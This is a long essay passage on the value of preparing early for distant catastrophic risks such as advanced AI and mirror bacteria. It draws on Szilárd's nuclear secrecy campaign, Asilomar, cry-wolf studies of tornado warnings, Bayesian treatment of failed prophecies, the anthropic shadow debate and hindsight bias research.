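When the Effective Altruism Forum carried a copy of the Global Priorities Project essay, readers raised objections. One argued that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and that talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that trying things out teaches lessons that planning can't, and that a movement may break up before it does the work it postponed. Ord had already accepted that early research could show whether a danger was credible and give the subject academic standing, but he valued it mainly for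 those effects. The reader replied that the direct value counts too, since somebody eventually has to do the work.

Another reader doubted that 25 to 35 years was long, and suggested that people who start before many others join do a larger share of the total work. Someone replied that this advantage cancels out, because whoever takes the easiest problems leaves harder ones for everyone else. That is true only if the others join before the danger arrives.

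In 2026 a curator of the forum revived the essay and asked whether the community had divided its effort well since 2014. Readers were polled on whether it should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. One agreed mildly, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems. Another wanted more growth on the model of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. A third said their answer depended largely on their belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. These comments lean towards Ord's advice, but they are weak evidence because they come from a few members of the movement itself.

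Ord gives better evidence in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which more than 10,000 people have joined by pledging part of their income to charity. About ten years ago the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared advanced AI would arrive too soon for it to matter, but many people now working on large risks tell him that it inspired them. Ord chose these successes, two of which are his own, and the essay doesn't count the movements and books that failed.

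The record on nearsightedness is mixed. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, warned that researchers could spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use an entirely different design. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, so that research would not have been wasted in this way. But the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, so nobody could have studied its particular weaknesses when Ord wrote his first essay.

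### When nobody knows the date

In 2014, Ord advised planning for a danger some decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what follows if the danger might come much sooner. Work that helps only if the danger arrives early has to happen now, whereas people in later decades can still work on a danger that arrives late. Because few people will ever have the chance to prepare for the early case, each of them may make more difference.

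Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a formula. He compared a little extra work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with the same amount of work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (R₂/R₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of early and late arrival. The n terms account for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant today's work would be in each case, and the R terms are the total effort that people will have put into each problem by the time they need a solution. The last fraction is upside down because Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of effort adds equally to the chance of success. An extra year of work therefore adds ten times as much to the chance of solving a problem that gets a tenth as much total effort.

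His colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but the three figures multiply to 3.3, so work on the early case was still about three times as valuable. In a second model, work today attracts more work tomorrow, as Ord's growth does, which reversed the result and made work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates came from only five to eight people and varied so widely that the ratio in the first model is about 0.12 with the lowest figures and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so both deserve some effort.

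He suspected that people neglect the possibility of a danger coming early partly because they hate to look silly. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time. The same applies to a new pandemic or any other danger with an uncertain date.

Forethought adds that the best choice depends on what someone can contribute. Experienced researchers can start at once, so they have the most influence if AI arrives early. Donors can do more if it arrives somewhat later, because new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its estimates depend on guesses about how well society would handle each case.

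By March 2026 Ord was also urging governments and universities to prepare for the early arrival of AI able to transform the world. His median date for such AI was 2038, but his 80 percent range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He put the chance of its arriving within five years at only about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. He worried that people already working on AI risk were neglecting these longer projects.

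That conclusion depends on the forecast. Ord also reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. If Kokotajlo is right, a book begun in 2026 that needs five years to have an effect will more likely than not come too late.

### A search for early successes

If acting decades ahead often works, history should contain clear examples. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group, looked for some among 20 leads from internet searches, friends, colleagues and responses to a bounty. One researcher spent about half an hour on each lead and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: how many years ahead people acted, how little feedback they had, how complex a prediction they needed, how new the threat was, how severe it was, how narrowly the remedy fitted it, and how little support other scientists gave. The number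 of years carried nearly half the weight, and the lack of feedback almost a quarter.

| Case | Score | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd's efforts on nuclear weapons (for comparison) | 7.24 | Unclear how soon he expected a bomb |
| Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | Feedback available throughout |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project on encryption that quantum computers can't break | 6.80 | Little information on how it began |
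| Preparation for solar storms that could damage power grids | 6.74 | Unclear who did what, and when |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | Political negotiation was a large part of the difficulty |
| Efforts against a fungus that kills banana plants | 6.12 | Many chances to learn from infected farms |
| Asilomar conference on genetic engineering (for comparison) | 5.70 | The danger, if real, was immediate |
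| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 | The harm was already happening |

AI Impacts found no clear example of lonely work on a distant problem, though it thought more research might show that six cases qualify. The scores measure how closely a case resembles such work, not whether the work succeeded or the danger was real. *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99, higher than Asilomar. The scores are very uncertain. More than half of the cases had upper estimates above Szilárd's score, and all but four had lower estimates below Asilomar's.

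The half hour spent on each case also left room for mistakes. AI Impacts credits Fleming with warning of resistance more than 20 years before the first documented cases. But in 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, and hospital doctors were finding resistant infections by the late 1940s. Fleming's warning, the best new candidate, was therefore much less far-sighted than its score suggests.

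The most useful finding is that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from. New Orleans had earlier hurricanes before Katrina, and Swiss planners preparing mountain defences could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common even where people don't expect it, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. The survey contains few real tests of specific work done without feedback, so it can't show whether such work tends to fail or whether people rarely try it.

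### Szilárd and the bomb

Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two, and each of those did the same to another atom, the energy released would grow rapidly. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and told the British authorities that it might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*.

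In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within a few friendly countries. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes Szilárd's prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists received him coolly.

They had good reasons, since nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. The historian Alex Wellerstein shows on his blog Restricted Data that most of the patent describes devices that would not have worked. One relied on carbon and beryllium exchanging pairs of bound neutrons, which nobody had observed. A reader objected that Ernest Rutherford had suggested such particles in 1920, so the idea was not eccentric, but Szilárd still had no element that behaved as he needed. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein adds that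 Szilárd wanted to start his tests with iridium, fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table.

The researcher Katja Grace investigated the case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. She concluded that Szilárd's patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military in it, according to MIRI's *New report*. Thinking of a chain reaction early also gave him little advantage. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that after news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. But Szilárd's five years of thinking had prepared him to understand at once what fission might mean, and he began trying to control the news.

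That campaign nearly worked. Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris in February 1939, saying that a telegram might follow if American physicists decided on secrecy. Weeks passed without one, so the French assumed that the plan had been dropped and published their first results. By the end of March, Szilárd and his friends had persuaded the physicists at Columbia University to hold back their papers, and leading British scientists soon agreed to help. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because a mistaken press report suggested that the Americans had already published. His group's next paper, in April, helped prompt official research in Britain and Germany.

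Szilárd's secrecy campaign had more success in 1940, after war had made the danger obvious. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In June, a committee of American physicists began screening all papers on fission. Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution because it created institutions that lasted after it ended.

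The letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939 achieved less. It led to a small advisory committee that did little. The committee's chairman later filed away a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The programme accelerated after British scientists made their case to American colleagues in person in 1941. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect on when the bomb was built.

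Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because Germany was far behind the United States for other reasons. Szilárd was right that nuclear weapons were a danger, though Germany never came close to building the bomb he feared most. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the mistaken belief in a race with Germany mainly sped up the development of a dangerous technology. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Szilárd bears little responsibility for that, but the case still shows how an early warning can speed up the thing it warns about.

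### Asilomar: caution that scientists could undo

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of genetic engineering until they understood the hazards better.

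About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with stricter precautions for those with a higher estimated risk, and to leave the most dangerous ones alone. The precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years, after tests and experience had revealed no special danger.

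Some participants decided they had overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, was publicly attacking the restrictions by 1977 and came to regret his part in them. Berg agreed that the feared harms had not appeared, but he still defended the meeting, because nobody had that evidence in 1975 and openness about the risks had won public trust.

Berg's case is stronger, given what people knew at the time. The rules delayed some research, including work on tumour viruses, but they let most experiments go ahead, and officials could loosen them as evidence came in. Officials had no comparable way to adjust the swine flu programme of 1976. But Asilomar offers little evidence about acting decades ahead, because scientists were ready to do the experiments and could learn within a few years whether their fears were justified.

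### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar question about organisms that nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things generally use only one form of each. All known organisms have right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune defences and the viruses that normally kill bacteria work largely by binding to molecules of the usual shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. BBC Science Focus describes the worst case as a wave of disease, crop failures and ecological chaos.

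In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, credits the warning with bringing the subject to international attention. Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the attempt. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that experts still expected the work to take 10 to 30 years, and that nobody was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. As recently as 2019, though, public money from the European Union, the United States and China had supported projects on mirror life.

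Nearsightedness is less of a problem for mirror life than it was for Szilárd's patent, because researchers need only refrain from making the organism, which doesn't require predicting its details or inventing a remedy. Stopping also sacrifices little while no company or laboratory depends on the work. NTI's *Risky Business* makes this argument for early rules, and also cites mirror life's risks and lack of practical benefit.

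It is hard to decide which steps towards mirror life to ban. Mirror versions of single molecules can't reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But WHO (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins among the possible key steps towards mirror life. Banning the finished organism would sacrifice almost nothing, but banning every step towards it would also block medical research, to prevent a danger that may be decades away.

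So far, most of the response has been voluntary. Participants at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but the biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that it did not take effect immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria.

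The United States went further in July 2026 by barring federal funds for mirror-life research. Institutions that break the policy can lose their funding and be shut out of new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work, and restricting that would take a law from Congress. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

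The same American policy covers much other research on dangerous microbes, and its drawbacks are clearest there. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the article that Huxiu republished, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

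Restraint also has to last as long as anyone could make a mirror organism, so countries will want a way to check that nobody has made one. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror organisms.

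## What false alarms do to later warnings

When scientists warned about mirror life in 2024, the public had already lived through false alarms about famine, swine flu and Iraq's weapons. Such false alarms can make people stop listening, whether or not a new warning deserves attention. They can also lead people to conclude, perhaps correctly, that warnings of this kind are usually wrong. Researchers can measure this loss of attention, called the cry-wolf effect, but how much attention people should lose depends on how likely the new warning is to be right.

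### Tornado warnings

Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, especially American tornado warnings, because forecasters issue them often and record which ones come true. About three in four are false alarms, usually because no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. The share varies across the country, and the economists Simmons and Sutter used that variation to study casualties from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

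That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of severe weather in their county what they had done. Where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower. But nearly two-thirds of the respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false, and these impressions didn't predict whether people took action. False alarms that people hadn't noticed probably didn't put them off, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

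Other studies have found no effect, including most earlier research on hurricanes and floods, according to Trainor and colleagues. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and few lived anywhere with reliable warnings, so the surveys could easily have missed a difference between good and bad warning systems.

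Some of the disagreement may come from how often the alarm fails and whether anyone explains why. According to Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a single false alarm doesn't usually reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, but repeated ones can. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren has gone off by mistake many times. The mayor told Nautilus (*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*) that he still drives to the evacuation site each time, but "nobody's coming up".

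American forecasters now wait for stronger signs of a tornado before issuing a warning, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in the change. But he and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, which suggested that forecasters couldn't save lives by reducing false alarms at the expense of warning time, or the reverse.

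### What experiments show

Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, a problem that experiments avoid. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 students each managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money. Leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if they froze, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer program advised the students when to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was from group to group.

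| Program advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Students followed the advice less with the most cautious version of the program, which gave too many false alarms, and with the least cautious one, which missed most of the freezes. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice or how well they decided. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more than cutting false alarms did.

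Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather was extreme and they had no protection. They saw a forecast and named the most they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts that exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that understated it. In the tenth season every group received accurate forecasts, though nobody told them so.

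When that last forecast was a warning, people with a history of false alarms offered 305 points on average, compared with 330 for those whose forecasts had been accurate. The difference is about 8 percent, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect, and people with a history of false alarms remained just as sensitive to it. False alarms in the first three seasons still reduced offers in the tenth, by about as much as recent ones did. People who had lived through missed alarms offered more than the accurate group, both after a warning (349 points against 330) and without one (202 against 170).

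The 8 percent drop was smaller than the false alarms justified, so people in this experiment were too trusting after them. In the first nine seasons, about 75 percent of warnings had come true for the accurate group but only about 42 percent for the false-alarm group. Someone who judged warnings only by that record and wanted the highest average winnings would have offered about 370 points in the accurate group and 210 in the false-alarm group.

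Warnings that include a probability seem to lose less credibility when the disaster doesn't happen. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experimental study, found that flat recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they conveyed false certainty. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. Ehrlich couldn't use that defence because he had treated mass famine as almost certain.

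### Dangers that have never happened

In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulated how trust in flood warnings changes over centuries in a community beside a river. The community's preparedness is the average of its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct warning adds 0.1 to trust, while a false alarm or a missed flood subtracts 0.1. In one run, a string of false alarms over about ten years lowered trust. A flood twelve years later did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, even though forecasters had predicted it. Trust mattered most where levees made floods rare, because people there had few floods to remember and forecasters had few chances to be right.

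The model assumes the cry-wolf effect, so it can't show that the effect exists. But it suggests why the effect could be severe for warnings about existential risks. Nobody remembers a human extinction, and no correct warning of one can restore trust afterwards. In the model, even a community that began with complete trust would have no preparedness left after ten false alarms if it had no floods to remember.

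Real people may be more forgiving, and warnings of existential risk differ from tornado warnings in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The same agency issues tornado warnings several times a year and asks households to shelter for a few minutes. Warnings about humanity's future come from different people, often decades apart, who ask governments for money or restrictions. People therefore have less reason to blame a new warner for an old mistake, but more incentive to look for an excuse to ignore the warning. None of these studies tested whether a false alarm about one danger makes people ignore a warning about another. Critics do cite old alarms against new ones, as some did with OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing its language model GPT-2, but those critics might have been just as sceptical without the example. The weather studies make it plausible that people would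 pay less attention after repeated false alarms, but they can't show how much less.

### How much less people should listen

Suppose a source starts warning of catastrophe and nobody knows how reliable it is. It may be informative, with 1 in 5 of its warnings true, or it may be noise, with only 1 in 1,000 true. If the two are equally likely, the chance that its first warning is true is about 10 percent.

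Now suppose that ten warnings in a row turn out false. An informative source would do that badly about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), while a noisy one would do so 99 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰). By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the chance that the source is informative falls from 50 percent to

0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 0.990) ≈ 0.098

and the chance that its next warning is true becomes

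0.098 × 0.2 + 0.902 × 0.001 ≈ 0.02

The ten failures have therefore cut the chance from 10 percent to 2 percent. People would be right to take the source much less seriously.

They should also change what they do only if the new probability is below their break-even probability. A government should still buy the $10 billion precaution described earlier, because a 2 percent chance is far above its break-even probability of 1 in 8,000. But 2 percent is below the 1 in 40 that a philanthropist would need, so the philanthropist should now refuse a precaution that looked worthwhile at 10 percent.

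| False alarms so far | Chance that the source is informative | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.33% |
| 30 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The last column never falls below 0.1 percent, however long the run of failures, because of the assumption that even a warning that is pure noise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If that chance were one in a million, the next warning would have less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right after 34 false alarms, and the government should stop paying too.

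The example also assumes that people judge a warning only by who issued it, but in practice they can look at the evidence too. If an astronomer who has raised ten false alarms warns of an eleventh asteroid and publishes its orbit, other astronomers can check the orbit without trusting her. A poor record matters most when outsiders can't check the reasoning. It matters less if some of the earlier dangers were real and people prevented them, since those warnings weren't false.

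### The argument from failed prophecies

A common reason for dismissing existential risk is that people have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and it is still here. The political scientist Ryan Briggs made this argument about AI, and *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied to him. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People have predicted the end of the world many times.
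2. Every such prediction has failed so far.
3. Today's warnings are predictions of the same kind.
4. So today's warnings are very probably false.
5. So people can safely ignore them.

The step from 4 to 5 fails because, as the Bayesian example shows, a warning can be very probably false and still justify a precaution. Suppose 200 predictions have failed and none has succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being right. It would take almost 8,000 failures to lower that to 1 in 8,000. The rule's estimates are high, since it gives the very first prediction an even chance, but it shows how long a record of failure has to be before the record alone can justify dismissing a warning.

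Premise 3 is also open to dispute, because predictions of the end of the world have little in common except their conclusion. Some people derived a date from scripture, and others calculated the path of a comet. The first group's failure is almost no evidence against the second. The forum post mentions this reply, along with the claim that modern arguments are more sophisticated. But anyone can avoid a bad track record by defining the class of comparable predictions narrowly enough. A warning about AI belongs with religious prophecies if the class is "predictions of doom", with Ehrlich's famine if it is "scientists' predictions of doom", and with nothing at all if it is "predictions about machines cleverer than people". The share of past warnings that proved true changes with each choice. A fairer approach is to group warnings by the method used to reach them. Ehrlich's failure then counts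 more than a medieval preacher's against anyone who extrapolates a trend.

Briggs's own case is that the story of AI risk follows the outline of messianic prophecy so closely that the match would be an exceptional coincidence if the story were true. In the discussion below the post, he said one reply was underrated, namely that the danger may be real but so strange that people can describe it only through stories they already know. If so, the resemblance would come mostly from the people telling the story and would be little evidence about the danger itself.

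Another reply is that a sceptic's perfect record proves little. Imagine a volcano that erupts once in 1,000 years, and a forecaster who announces every year that it won't. She is right 99.9 percent of the time. A second forecaster raises ten false alarms in those 1,000 years and one before the eruption, so she is right 99 percent of the time. If the town loses 1 by evacuating and 1,000 in an eruption without an evacuation, it loses 1,000 by listening to the first forecaster and 11 by listening to the second. Someone who rejects every warning of existential catastrophe will likewise be right until the catastrophe happens, but nobody can learn anything from the rejections, because they would be the same whatever the evidence. This doesn't show that any particular warning is informative, since a forecaster who predicted an eruption every year would be just as uninformative.

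### Prophecies that nobody could have recorded

The forum post favors a different answer. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who checks the record will find that such predictions have always failed, however dangerous the world is.

This applies only to prophecies of extinction. Plenty of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, and they would have remembered who had warned them. But for extinction itself the argument has a formal version, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity's ancestors would have survived it. Among the worlds that still contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

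PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, the share is about 9 percent. Observers who estimate the danger from their own history will on average underestimate it by a factor of more than five. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), calls the ratio of the actual danger to the estimate the anthropic overconfidence parameter. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so history would seem to offer no guide to events that nobody could survive.

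In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about events that would destroy the whole planet. If intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to appear, they argued, any observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if such events sterilise a typical neighbourhood in space every 1,000 years. They therefore used the ages of planets as evidence that survival couldn't distort. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. From this they inferred that such events happen less than about once in a billion years.

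Thomas (2024) thinks the whole worry is mistaken in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some past period was either 50 percent or 10 percent, and that people had a 10 percent chance of surviving one. The geological record shows no eruption. Among survivors, a record with no eruption is almost as likely at the high rate (91 percent) as at the low one (99 percent), so it favours the low rate by only 1.09 to 1, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But people had a 55 percent chance of surviving the period at the high rate and a 91 percent chance at the low one, so their survival favours the low rate by 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1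 in favour of the low rate. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history but was never in danger. The Martian would compare a 90 percent chance of no eruption at the low rate with a 50 percent chance at the high rate, and would also get 1.8 to 1.

Toby, a commenter on the forum post, had reached the same conclusion with a thought experiment. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and each head may turn a blue tile red. People whose tile stays blue will on average have seen too few heads, but their best estimate of the coin's bias is still the share of heads they saw. Toby asked why being alive should be different from seeing a blue tile. The post's author answered that a person can see a red tile but can't observe being dead. That is true, but Thomas argues it doesn't matter, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have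 had other evidence.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can argue that, with enough planets in the universe, observers will exist somewhere at almost any rate of catastrophe, so the fact that somebody survived is very little evidence about that rate. But people also know that this planet survived, which would have been much less likely if the rate were high. Thomas's argument therefore seems better, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

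If Thomas is right, the record of failed extinction prophecies still counts as evidence, even though nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Humanity's long survival is reassuring about natural dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and if nature had had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping the species out each year, the odds of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. The record is too short to be reassuring about newer dangers. If nuclear weapons had had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026. Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, so there is no record of surviving that danger.

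## How each error looks afterwards

Most dangers leave some record, but people who read it already know what happened, which distorts their view of both errors. A missed warning leaves victims, and investigators who search the files after a disaster often find that somebody had warned of it, as Lucy Deane did about asbestos dust. The harm from a needless precaution is usually spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year 2000 computer bug, about A$630 per person, and nobody can name the people who would have been better off if the money had been spent on something else. The 1976 swine flu vaccine was unusual because doctors could count its victims.

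### When prevention hides the danger

A precaution that worked can look the same afterwards as a needless one, because in both cases money was spent and no disaster happened. This similarity causes the preparedness paradox, in which people decide that a successful precaution was never needed. The paradox is easy to confuse with a self-defeating prophecy, which is a prediction that fails because people act on it. If a forecaster predicts that a river will flood a town, and the residents build a levee that holds, the prediction was self-defeating. The preparedness paradox arises only if the residents then decide that they never needed the levee. *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* describes a separate idea, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox", which holds that a measure can do a great deal of good across a population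 while doing very little for each person in it.

During a pandemic, the mistake is easy to make. *Mechanics of pandemics* points out that when a disease puts many people in hospital, governments have to keep infections very low to avoid overwhelming hospitals, so most people never know anyone who is ill. If 1 person in 10,000 is infected at a given time, someone with 150 acquaintances has only about a 1.5 percent chance of knowing someone who is infected, while the restrictions affect everybody.

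Israeli health officials had a similar problem in 2013, when they found poliovirus in sewage before anyone had been paralysed and asked parents to vaccinate their children again. A public health physician interviewed for *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy* said it would have been much easier to persuade people after a case of polio. Good measurements don't always prevent the mistake either. Scientists tracked the damage to the ozone layer for decades, yet in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that it was never worth worrying about, because people no longer talked about it.

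But officials who wasted money can also invoke the paradox. They will say that nothing happened because they acted, whether or not that is true, so the claim needs its own evidence.

### Why missed warnings look obvious

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group didn't learn what had happened. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information.

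On average, students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. According to one line in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. People investigating a disaster have a similar advantage when they read old memos, because the ones that warned of it stand out. At the time, those memos were mixed in with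 many others.

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed what people who didn't know the outcome would have said. Those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found only a small effect when they pooled all the comparisons. But Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later researchers found the bias in many kinds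 of experiments and real-world settings. The bias is probably real, though its size in any particular case is uncertain.

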